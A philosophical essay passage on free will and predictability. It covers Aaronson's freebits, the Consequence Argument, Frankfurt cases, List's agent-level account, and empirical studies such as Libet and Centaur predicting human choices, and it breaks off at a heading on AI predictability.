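Current science doesn't settle whether quantum randomness affects how neurons fire. Sapolsky thinks quantum effects disappear before they reach the scale of neurons. Balaguer replies that laboratory instruments already magnify quantum events to visible size, and that neuroscientists describe the firing of neurons in terms of probabilities. The instruments show that such magnification is possible, but neither point shows that brains do it. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Balaguer that nobody knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary motion of molecules.

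### The weather and the gerbil

One objection is that if unpredictable quantum details make brains free, they should make the weather free too. Aaronson answers that the weather probably follows reliable probabilities, but a brain's decisions may not. A neuron fires when its incoming signals pass a threshold, so a tiny push to a neuron near its threshold could change the odds of a decision, and one bad decision can change a person's life.

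This is a plausible difference between brains and weather, but random disturbances in the brain might outweigh the effect of a freebit. The answer also doesn't exclude simpler systems. Background radiation causes a few percent of the static on an old television, so if those photons carry freebits, the television magnifies them into visible specks, yet nobody would say it has free will. Aaronson can accept this, because he claims only that free will requires Knightian freedom, so a television could have Knightian freedom without free will.

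The gerbil objection, which Aaronson considers the most serious one aimed specifically at freebits, questions whether free will requires Knightian freedom. In this thought experiment, a deterministic AI converses well enough to pass for a human. Across the room, a gerbil scurries about in a box, and its movements have no reliable probabilities. Sensors send these movements to the AI, which uses them to choose between options it rates about equally. This gives the AI Knightian freedom. If someone unplugs the sensors, it loses that freedom, and anyone with a copy of its program can predict what it will say. It seems absurd that a gerbil could determine whether the AI has free will, and no less absurd if the same source of unpredictability were inside a brain.

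Aaronson answers that the gerbil is easy to separate from the AI. Another gerbil or an ordinary random number generator could replace it, and the same program would keep running. The gerbil is therefore part of the AI's surroundings, like the questions people type. In a brain, the source of uncertainty might be so mixed up with thought and memory that nobody could replace it without changing the person.

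If brains are like that, Aaronson has found a real difference between a brain and the AI, one that would matter to anyone who hoped to live on as a digital copy. But this difference doesn't answer the objection. Engineers could spread the gerbil's randomness through every circuit of the AI, so that nobody could remove it without wrecking the machine. Nobody could then copy the AI, but it would still break ties for no reason of its own. The AI unplugged from the gerbil understands the same questions and weighs the same considerations as before. Others can now predict what it will do, but if it had any freedom with the gerbil, it is hard to see how it has lost any.

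### What does a random number generator add to a decision?

The bank could settle its borderline loan applications with any of three sources of randomness. They differ in how well anyone could predict the result:

| Source | Best possible forecast | Could the applicant's letter change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that start from a secret seed | The exact answer | No |
| Radioactive decay | The exact odds | No |
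| A gerbil, if its movements carry freebits | Not even reliable odds | No |

Randomness can still be useful. If two applicants are equally deserving and the bank can afford only one loan, a lottery is fair, and nobody can cheat by working out the result beforehand. But these benefits depend on using randomness only to break ties. If the engineers let the generator reverse 5% of all decisions, the program would be harder to predict, but it would also turn down about 50 of every 1,000 people it should have accepted.

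A libertarian could say that a quantum generator removes one obstacle to freedom in a machine that already weighs reasons well. Aaronson imagines a robot that takes its random numbers from decaying nuclei, and he thinks it obviously wouldn't lose its free will if someone replaced the nuclei with a deterministic simulation. But if the nuclei were the robot's only source of chance, its choices would now be determined, and an incompatibilist would have to say that it had lost its freedom. She would have to say this even though the robot would still weigh the same reasons in the same way and break ties each way about equally often.

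## Can a system be fully predictable and still have free will?

Suppose a machine scans Alice without harming her and predicts every choice she will ever make. It seals each prediction in an envelope, which Alice opens after she has chosen. The prediction is always right.

Aaronson uses a machine like this to distinguish two kinds of compatibilism. Weak compatibilism is the view that Alice can have free will in a world where impersonal laws govern everything, though perhaps not in one where engineers could build the machine. Strong compatibilism is the view that she can have free will even if the machine exists. (If the laws involve chance, the machine only has to give accurate probabilities.)

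Aaronson's view fits weak compatibilism but not strong compatibilism. He thinks that if outsiders could predict everything Alice does, they would fully understand how she works, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would still say she had free will. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael, 2016) argues that people could defy any prediction they hear, even if the laws are deterministic, but Alice can't do this if the predictions stay in sealed envelopes until after she acts. Aaronson expects that reading them afterwards would change her view of herself just as much as reading them beforehand.

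A compatibilist would find it hard to argue that predictability rules out free will. If engineers finish a machine on Tuesday that can predict Alice's choices, and tell nobody, she makes her choices on Wednesday in the same way as on Monday. So her free will would have to depend on whether anyone could build the machine, which depends on how much an outsider could find out about the causes of her choices. But a compatibilist already accepts that her choices can be free even if their causes guarantee them, and it isn't clear why it should matter whether someone can find those causes out.

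### The Consequence Argument in steps

An incompatibilist will say that Alice's trouble began long before the machine. *No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 critique of several recent compatibilist theories, sets out the most widely discussed version of van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. It is about facts that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about, and it uses two rules:

- **Rule Alpha:** Nobody has a choice about anything that is logically necessary.
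- **Rule Beta:** If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p then q, then nobody has a choice about q.

Rule Beta sounds right in ordinary cases. If nobody has a choice about an asteroid hitting the Moon tonight, or about it leaving a crater if it hits, then nobody has a choice about the crater.

Let P be the complete state of the world at some time before people existed, L the laws of nature, and Q the fact that Alice lies today.

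1. If determinism is true, it is logically necessary that if P and L are true, Q is true.
2. So it is logically necessary that if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true.
3. By Rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about the fact in step 2.
4. Nobody has a choice about P.
5. By Rule Beta, nobody has a choice about the fact that if L is true, Q is true.
6. Nobody has a choice about L.
7. By Rule Beta again, nobody has a choice about Q.

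Aaronson thinks the argument would be essentially the same if the past and the laws fixed only the probability that Alice lies. But the revised argument seems weaker, because it would show only that she has no choice about the probability. A libertarian such as Kane could reply that she still has a choice about whether to lie.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Rule Beta. Suppose someone could have tossed a coin but didn't. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody could have ensured that it landed heads, and the same is true of tails. Rules Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But the person who could have tossed it did, because tossing it would have made it land heads or tails. Van Inwagen revised the argument to avoid this problem, and the main dispute is still about steps 4 and 6.

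Some compatibilists reject step 4. They say that Alice was able to tell the truth, and that if she had done so, the past would have been different. David Lewis and others reject step 6 and say that the laws would have been different. Neither group thinks she can change the past or break a law. Both answers have a drawback, because we normally assume that the past and the laws limit what we can do now. Aaronson's freebit proposal rejects step 4 only for microscopic facts that have left no record.

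If either answer works, it also works with a machine predicting Alice's choice. Had Alice told the truth, the machine would have used different data or different laws, and the envelope would have contained a different prediction.

### What does "could have done otherwise" mean?

Other compatibilists start from the meaning of "could". G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer held that a person could have done otherwise as long as she would have done so if she had chosen or tried to. Perfect prediction does not remove this ability. The machine may correctly predict that Alice will lie, while it remains true that she would have told the truth if she had tried.

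The man whose agoraphobia prevents him from choosing to go outside is a problem for this account, which implies that he can go outside because he would if he chose to. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) adds a logical objection adapted from Keith Lehrer. Suppose the man doesn't try to go outside, and suppose that if he doesn't try, he can't. It follows that he can't go outside, but not that he would fail if he tried. So "he can go outside" doesn't mean the same as "he would succeed if he tried".

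A newer version of the account appeals to general abilities. List's example is a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general ability, but she can do little to play better at that moment. Responsibility seems to depend on what a person can do at the time.

A compatibilist could repair the account by adding a test for reasons-responsiveness like Fischer and Ravizza's, which the man with agoraphobia fails. An incompatibilist will object that the test is still about what Alice would do in slightly different circumstances, when the question is whether she could have told the truth in her exact circumstances.

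### Frankfurt's cases

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. In a typical version of his example, Black wants Jones to shoot someone and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones is about to decide against the shooting, Black will use the device to make him decide in favour of it. But Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided deciding to shoot, yet he seems just as much to blame as he would have been without the device. If so, a compatibilist can accept that determinism removes alternatives and still hold people responsible for what they do.

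Black must be able to predict Jones's decision early enough to step in. Kane and David Widerker base an objection on this requirement. If some earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, the decision is already determined, and an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is responsible for it. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still decide against the shooting before Black reacts, so he has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have designed more elaborate cases to escape this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeed.

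The example is therefore unlikely to persuade an incompatibilist. It does help with the narrower question of whether a predictor's mere presence takes away responsibility. Black's device doesn't seem to excuse Jones, because it plays no part in what he does, and the machine with the envelopes likewise plays no part in Alice's choices.

List thinks free will requires alternatives, but he suggests handling such cases by separating the limits that come from an agent's own state from those that come from his surroundings. Black is part of Jones's surroundings, so Jones's own state may leave both decisions open even though Black would block one of them.

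### Dennett on the free will worth wanting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked which kinds of free will are "worth wanting". As List explains, Dennett thought we need the abilities that people normally acquire as they grow up, which let them deal flexibly with a complicated world. He thought these abilities had evolved because they help animals survive. He didn't think we also need a power to overrule the laws of nature or control over everything that formed our characters. Nothing in this account requires the abilities we do need to be hard to predict.

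Dennett gives the example of Martin Luther, who refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took Luther at his word and still considered the choice free because it was Luther's own. List thinks Luther could have recanted but wasn't willing to abandon his values. On either reading, a friend who knew Luther's convictions might have predicted his answer, and this would hardly make Luther less responsible for it. List also gives the example of his own dislike of alcoholic drinks, which lets his friends predict that he will order something else in a restaurant. He still chooses his drink, and they can predict it because they understand his reasons.

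In later work, Dennett argued that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. A driver who sees a cyclist and brakes has avoided a collision, even if the past guaranteed that she would brake. Dennett and Christopher Taylor also proposed a broad reading of "could have done otherwise", on which we consider situations slightly different from the actual one. A golfer who misses a short putt, but would have holed it in most nearly identical situations, could have holed it. Christian List worries that this reading may look ad hoc without a principled reason for deciding which differences to allow.

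Aaronson objects to talk of what is "worth wanting" because wanting something doesn't make it true. He is right, but Dennett's question is partly about which ability should matter when we praise and blame people, and facts about physics alone can't settle that. A sceptic can agree that people have all the abilities Dennett describes and still deny that they deserve blame for how they use them, because, as Sapolsky argues, nobody chose the history that shaped them.

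### List's two levels

List's own theory makes the stronger claim that it is possible for Alice to do otherwise even in a deterministic world, without the condition "if she had tried". Determinism implies that only one future sequence of events is physically possible, while List thinks free will requires that more than one action be possible for the agent. These two claims conflict only if having one physically possible future means the agent has only one possible action, which List denies.

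Consider the man with a job offer in another city. A physicist could describe him and his surroundings by giving the exact state of every particle, which we can call a microstate. A psychologist would say that he is deliberating, and countless microstates fit that description. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Microstate 1 | Deliberating | Accepts the job |
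| Microstate 2 | Deliberating | Refuses the job |

Each microstate leads to exactly one outcome, so the physical level is deterministic, but the psychological description "deliberating" is consistent with both outcomes. According to List, an action is possible for an agent if it happens in at least one physically possible history that matches the agent's actual history so far, when both are described in terms of our best theory of agency. Accepting and refusing both pass this test. Two histories can be psychologically identical until Monday and then diverge, even though histories that are physically identical until then never diverge.

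List also thinks this is close to what people ordinarily mean by "can". He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can, in view of" something that the context supplies. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. Kratzer describes a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells him that the question makes no sense, because the murderer couldn't have, given the whole situation, including all his dispositions. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what the man could have done in view of certain aspects of the situation.

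In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles also argues that determinism rules out a different kind of possibility from the one free will needs, but questions List's agent-level approach.

### Is this openness only ignorance?

The man is in only one of the two microstates. If he is in microstate 1, he will accept the job, and refusing seems to have been possible only as far as the psychologist could tell.

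*No Easy Compatibilism* illustrates this objection with a video game. A player thinks she can bring about either of two results from the current state of the game. Two different strings of code could have produced that state, and each leads to only one of the results. If she looked at the code, she would see that only one result had ever been available. The article concludes that the openness in List's model is "only an epistemic limitation", and that to get real alternatives he would have to reject step 4 or step 6, as other compatibilists do. *Free will as a higher level phenomenon* (Gebharter 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by combining the physical and agent levels in a probabilistic model. In that model, determinism at the physical level makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agent level too.

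The table would also fit a coin, which has no free will. Many microstates count as "spinning in the air", and some lead to heads and others to tails, so that description leaves both results open.

List thinks we should regard a system as choosing between options only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than other descriptions do. A coin, a thermostat or a simple chess program doesn't meet this condition, because we can explain its behaviour perfectly well without mentioning choice. Human behaviour is harder to explain that way. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List imagines asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to take him to King's Cross. It would be extremely hard to explain in purely physical terms what the two successful trips have in common, but it is easy if we suppose that each driver understood where List wanted to go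 and had a reason to take him there.

List believes we should accept something as real if our best explanations require it. Unemployment, for example, is real even though it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. The social sciences explain what people do by assuming that they choose among several options, so List concludes that those options are real too.

This answers the coin counterexample, because List requires agency as well as openness. It is less successful at showing that the man's options are open in a different way from the coin's. To explain his choice, we may only need to suppose he believed he could accept or refuse. An economist can explain why he accepted by saying he compared the salaries and preferred the higher one, and this explanation works just as well if some detail of his brain had already ruled out a refusal. List points out that adding or removing an option can change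 what a theory predicts people will do, even when nobody chooses that option. But the change could come from people's beliefs about their options.

A version of the luck objection also applies to List's view. If the man's psychological state is consistent with both accepting and refusing, his acceptance might look like luck. List replies that an action can be possible for someone even if it is neither rational nor something he would endorse. For example, recanting was possible for Luther, but it didn't fit his values.

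List says his view would be refuted if psychologists discovered laws under which each psychological state allowed only one action, because people would then have no alternatives in his sense. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing account for only part of the variation in what people do.

For List, whether predictability threatens free will depends on what the predictor relies on. The machine with the envelopes doesn't threaten Alice's free will if it works from her particles, but it would if it worked from her beliefs, desires and circumstances, using psychological laws without exceptions. His friends' predictions about his drinks don't rely on such laws, since people sometimes act against their preferences. List's view seems the wrong way round, because someone who always does what she has most reason to do would be predictable from her psychology, and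 most people would find that less worrying than being predictable from their particles. A compatibilist who bases free will on reasons-responsiveness avoids this result, because she doesn't need the psychological level to be indeterministic.

### The cook in the safe

Perhaps what matters is whether a prediction leaves out the person's own thinking. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, explore this idea through John, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The evening before, scientists had scanned him and his apartment with perfect accuracy and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer. The computer simulated the night and the morning and arrived at the same omelette. (The story assumes that physics is deterministic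 and that a computer can simulate it exactly.)

If the simulation finished before breakfast, the scientists can tell John that they had the answer before he had even thought of his wife. If it finished later, they can open the safe in front of him and say that his thoughts that morning had no effect on what happened inside it. Krumm and Müller argue that John must either have free will in both cases or lack it in both. In each, the computer reproduced his decision from the previous evening's data, and a faster processor wouldn't change anything about him. They therefore don't rely on arguments like Wolfram's and Lloyd's, which are about how quickly anyone can predict a decision.

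They think how the computer got its answer matters more. Suppose it had to simulate John's memories of his wife and feelings about her, and these led to the omelette in the simulation as they did in his kitchen. Then the prediction didn't bypass his thoughts. If we identify John with the pattern of his thoughts and feelings, rather than with the matter in his head, the safe contained another instance of John, and he was the source of the decision in both places. But if the computer found the answer by an unrelated method, John might rightly worry that his thoughts were never needed.

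Predicting a person's choice without simulating their brain seems to threaten their free will only if the prediction works regardless of their reasons. Suppose John's daughter has noticed that he always makes an omelette on his wedding anniversary. She can predict his breakfast without simulating his brain, but this shouldn't trouble him, because her prediction depends on his love for his wife.

A successful simulation may have to contain something like John's thoughts. Krumm and Müller turn this idea into a conjecture about universal computers, which are machines that can run any program. They suspect that, for many kinds of programs, every universal computer must go through the program's own steps in some form to reproduce what the program does. Standard textbook designs work this way, but it is difficult to state the conjecture so that it is neither false nor trivial.

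The conjecture can't cover every program, because some programs do pointless work. For example, a program might calculate an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal computer could recognise this program and stop at once.

It is also hard to say when one computer contains the steps of another. If any method of reading a computer's memory is allowed, a machine that only counts would contain every program, because the reading method could take the count, say 500, and run the program for 500 steps itself. But if only simple methods are allowed, they would miss the steps in a machine that goes through every one but encrypts most of its memory as it runs.

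Krumm and Müller end by suggesting that the reading method should preserve structure, so that similar states of one machine correspond to similar states of the other. They couldn't define "similar" satisfactorily and left the conjecture unproved. The later version of their paper, *Free agency and determinism*, doesn't fully answer the question either.

A proof would help a compatibilist who accepts that John's thoughts have causes and wants to know whether those thoughts are needed to explain what he does. It would not answer the Consequence Argument, because the state of the world before John's birth would still determine what he eats for breakfast.

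### Newcomb's problem

The machine that predicts Alice may also contain something very like a second Alice. Aaronson argues for this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. A predictor offers Alice two closed boxes, and she can take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has played this game hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

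Taking both boxes seems better, because the money is already in place and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the second alone. Yet everyone who takes only the second box leaves with $1,000,000, while everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Some people dismiss the puzzle, arguing that if such a predictor existed, Alice would have no free will and asking what she should do would be pointless. People who accept the set-up have disagreed for decades about which choice she should make.

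Aaronson would take one box. He says Alice could base her decision on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore need to know everything about her that might affect any decision, and he thinks it could do this only by running a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of her. While Alice is deliberating, she can't be sure that she isn't the copy. If she is, her choice affects what the predictor puts in the box through ordinary causation.

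This argument shows less than it seems to. Alice could base her decision on a friend's name, but most people wouldn't, so a predictor that asked people the day before what they thought of Newcomb's problem might be right nearly every time without copying anyone. A predictor that never failed, whatever people based their choices on, would need far more detail. Even then, it would be a copy in the relevant sense only if no very different method could give the same answers. Krumm and Müller were unable to prove something close to this.

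Aaronson is troubled by strong compatibilism largely because of the problems raised by copying people. He can't see what test would distinguish a perfect predictor of Alice from a second Alice, and a second Alice raises hard questions. For example, if a scanner sent Alice to Mars as information and someone then killed the original, it isn't obvious whether she would have travelled or died. He doesn't treat such puzzles as evidence that copying is impossible.

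If the machine can predict Alice only by having a second Alice weigh the same reasons and make up her mind, the prediction depends on the kind of deliberation that compatibilists care about. The duplication raises puzzles about which of the two is Alice, but those puzzles don't show that either lacks free will. An incompatibilist can reply that two determined deliberations are no freer than one, but that objection applied to Alice before anyone built the machine.

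## How well can human choices be predicted?

Nobody has built a machine like the one that predicts Alice or the computer in the safe that predicts John's omelette. But researchers have used brain recordings, questionnaires and past behaviour to try to predict what real people do. These studies measure predictability in practice. Some people have also drawn conclusions about free will from them, but the data give those conclusions little support.

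An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. About 15% of Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023, so predicting "no child" for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time. It also matters whether a forecast is about a population's average, a person's routine choices or a rare and important decision.

### Libet's clock

In 1983, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to make a simple hand movement whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot that circled a screen like a clock hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. According to *Volition and the Brain*, an article that revisits the experiment, a slow electrical change called the readiness potential began 635 milliseconds before the movement on average, but people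 felt the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts an action before the person consciously intends it.

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains that the readiness potential is hardly visible in a single recording. Researchers find it after the fact, rather than forecasting the movement, by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging backwards. They therefore include only the occasions when someone moved. If the same signal often rises and then fades without a movement, this method will not show it.

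The participants had also agreed beforehand to move. *The performance of mind* argues that they had already consciously decided to act, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. That seems right, and they had no reason to care about the timing.

### Schurger's reinterpretation

In 2012, the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that the early signal reflects random drift in the activity of the brain's movement areas rather than a decision. On their account, someone with no particular reason to move now or later will move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. The activity must be close to the threshold just before a crossing, and it is usually further away earlier. Lining up many recordings at the crossing and averaging them therefore produces a smooth ramp, even though nothing special happened where the ramp seems to begin.

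*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) tested whether the early brain signal, called the readiness potential, accompanies a conscious intention. The researchers asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On roughly half the trials a tone sounded first, and the students had to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to move. Twenty of them had a visible readiness potential, and in this group the signal before the tone was much the same whether they answered yes or no. It built up before the tone only when a student pressed the key within 200 milliseconds after it, too late to stop. When the researchers counted these presses as "yes" answers, the "yes" trials showed a build-up too, which may explain why some earlier studies had linked the signal to awareness.

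Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that a rival model, in which activity rises steadily at a speed that varies from trial to trial, can also account for the shape of the signal and how long people wait. If Schurger is right, the early part of the signal is a poor basis for predicting when someone will move, because the fluctuations that will determine the timing haven't happened yet. But this is a practical limit on prediction, since unmeasured deterministic processes could produce the same drift.

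### Forecasts from scans and single neurons

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and his colleagues used brain activity to predict people's choices. People in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they wanted, and used a stream of letters on a screen to report when they had decided. A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity went with each button, then predicted choices it had not learned from. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives the accuracy as 55–60%, compared with 50% for chance, up to seven seconds before people were aware of deciding. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and again found the earliest information about the choice at the very front of the brain.

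A coin toss may be too low a baseline. In a later experiment by Soon's group, people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and the program predicted their choices correctly 60% of the time, up to four seconds ahead. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) suggests that the program may have picked up patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, if someone switches options 60% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time without a scanner.

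In 2011, Itzhak Fried and his colleagues predicted decisions more accurately, but with much less warning. They recorded single neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons in an area involved in movement, they could detect an upcoming decision to move 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it, with more than 80% accuracy. This is stronger evidence than Libet's because the method works on single occasions. But Gavenas and colleagues report that a simulated network of neurons based on random drift can reproduce this kind of activity, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the patient has already decided unconsciously.

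### Why beating chance settles so little

If a program used brain scans to predict with 60% accuracy whether people would press a left or right button, that wouldn't show whether determinism is true. Every choice might be determined, with the scans clear enough to reveal only one in five. The program would then get those 20% right and guess half of the other 80% correctly, for a total of 60%. Or no choice might be determined, and earlier brain activity might only make one button 60% likely. A program that always picks the more likely button would also be right 60% of the time.

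If better instruments raised the accuracy close to 100%, that would be good evidence that such choices are determined, or nearly so. It wouldn't settle whether people have free will, because most compatibilists and sceptics don't base their views on whether choices can be predicted. It would matter more to a libertarian such as Balaguer, since a run of perfect forecasts of torn decisions would count heavily against his view. Picking a button for no reason is also a strange test case for responsibility, since nobody deserves blame for either choice.

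### Centaur and routine choices

Psychology experiments often record hundreds of small choices by the same person, such as which of two slot machines to play next. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model Llama on written records of 160 such experiments, covering about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, receives the instructions and a participant's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers tested it on the tenth of participants whose data they had kept out of the training.

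The measure is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, psychologists' specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Since e^−0.44 is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what people did, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but its predictions of individual choices were still far from certain.

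Critics have questioned what Centaur's predictions rely on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with a false instruction to always answer "J". Centaur didn't follow it and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur exploits statistical patterns without understanding the task. However, Centaur predicted choices best with the original instructions, and later work suggests that the order of past choices can't fully explain its success. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. Hiding what participants had seen and what feedback they had received removed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance.

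Oh and Gobet also found that models of very different sizes scored almost the same on the familiar experiments, as though they had reached a ceiling. They suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. That is reasonable for prediction from a written record of the experiment, but someone who could also observe the participants' brains might do better, so the ceiling doesn't show how predictable people are in principle. The models were much less reliable outside their training. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best model that lacked the extra training.

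*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. This criticism bears on free will more than Centaur's accuracy does. Compatibilists want to know whether people's reasons produced their choices, and a model can predict those choices correctly without showing whether they did.

Centaur also learned mostly about people in general, because its data don't show how the same person behaves in different experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people do several tasks each, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. When the model predicted slot-machine choices from a different type of task, its negative log-likelihood was 0.787, compared with 0.828 for Centaur. This means the typical probability given to the choice a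 person made rose from about 44% to 46%. People seem to carry some habits from one task to another, but knowing those habits improved prediction only a little.

### Simulating particular people

A language model can also imitate a particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using an AI interviewer, and also gave them surveys. They then asked a language model to answer 150 further questions, about subjects such as politics, religion and family, as each person would. A version of the paper revised in 2026 gives these results:

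| Method | Answers matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for a more striking figure. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that simulations based on the interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. On the revised figures, simulations using both the interview and surveys reach 92% on the same measure. But giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75%, which means much of the score doesn't depend on information about the individual. It is fairer to say that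 the simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

In principle, a predictor could match people's later answers more often than their own earlier answers do. Someone may answer a question differently the second time because of an argument she heard in between, and a predictor who knew about the argument might foresee the change.

The simulations predicted people's behavior less accurately than their opinions. In five economic games with real money, where players decided such things as how much to share with a stranger, the average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming that everyone would do what the average participant did gave an error of 0.28, so the two-hour life stories that had helped to predict opinions did not help here. When participants played again two weeks later, their own choices differed from their first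 ones by 0.21.

Populations are easier to predict than individuals because errors about individuals can cancel out, as in an insurer's forecast of road accidents. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that forecasts how different groups' answers divide between the options. On questions it wasn't trained on, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national distribution for every group came almost as close, at 5.6%.

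### How lives turn out

Longer forecasts of individual lives have been much less successful. In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*), 160 teams received data on thousands of American families from a child's birth to age nine and used it to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best forecasts were only slightly better than a simple four-variable model's, and errors varied much more between families than between methods.

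The teams' scores were R² values, which are 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best score for grades was 0.19. R² uses squared errors, and the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9, so that team's typical error was only about 10% smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were more predictable, such as a teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), but a model with a single variable usually did nearly as well as the complex ones. The paper used standard methods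 and only half of the families, so newer methods or larger datasets might do better.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the forecasts had missed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he often played video games. When his mother found out, she moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella did badly at school after her father died.

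Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error comes from imperfect methods. Irreducible error is the variation among people whose records look identical to the forecaster, and no method can remove it without more information. For example, Charles moved to the basement after the data ended at age nine, so the record could not include the move. Error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of data. If determinism is true, an external predictor would have no irreducible error.

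### Predicting who will have a child

Grades and income depend on many small choices and on other people. Having a child is closer to a single important decision, although biology and accidents also play a part. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The competition used two datasets, a detailed survey of 1,382 people and the official records of about six million.

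The organisers scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) with recall (the share of actual new parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect forecast scores 1. The best survey model scored 0.76. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 91% did (its precision), but it identified only 66% of those who had one (its recall). The best model using official records scored only 0.59, despite having data on many more people. The survey had the advantage of including people's own plans. A simple model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64, and the best model got much worse without this information. These forecasts worked largely because many people did what they had said they wanted to do, so their accuracy gives little reason to think those people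 were not free.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any forecast could achieve. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, with chance determining how quickly a couple conceived, whether a pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. The best possible score for the survey was between about 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The real forecasts scored lower, so better data or methods might still improve them. But they counted as chance everything that age, partnership and intentions didn't determine, including biological details that an external predictor would know.

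## How predictable are AI systems?

AI systems are easy to predict in some respects and hard to predict in others. An AI system's state is data that engineers can save, copy and run as often as they like, so they can come close to replaying a choice from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Yet AI systems regularly surprise the people who build them.

### How a language model produces text

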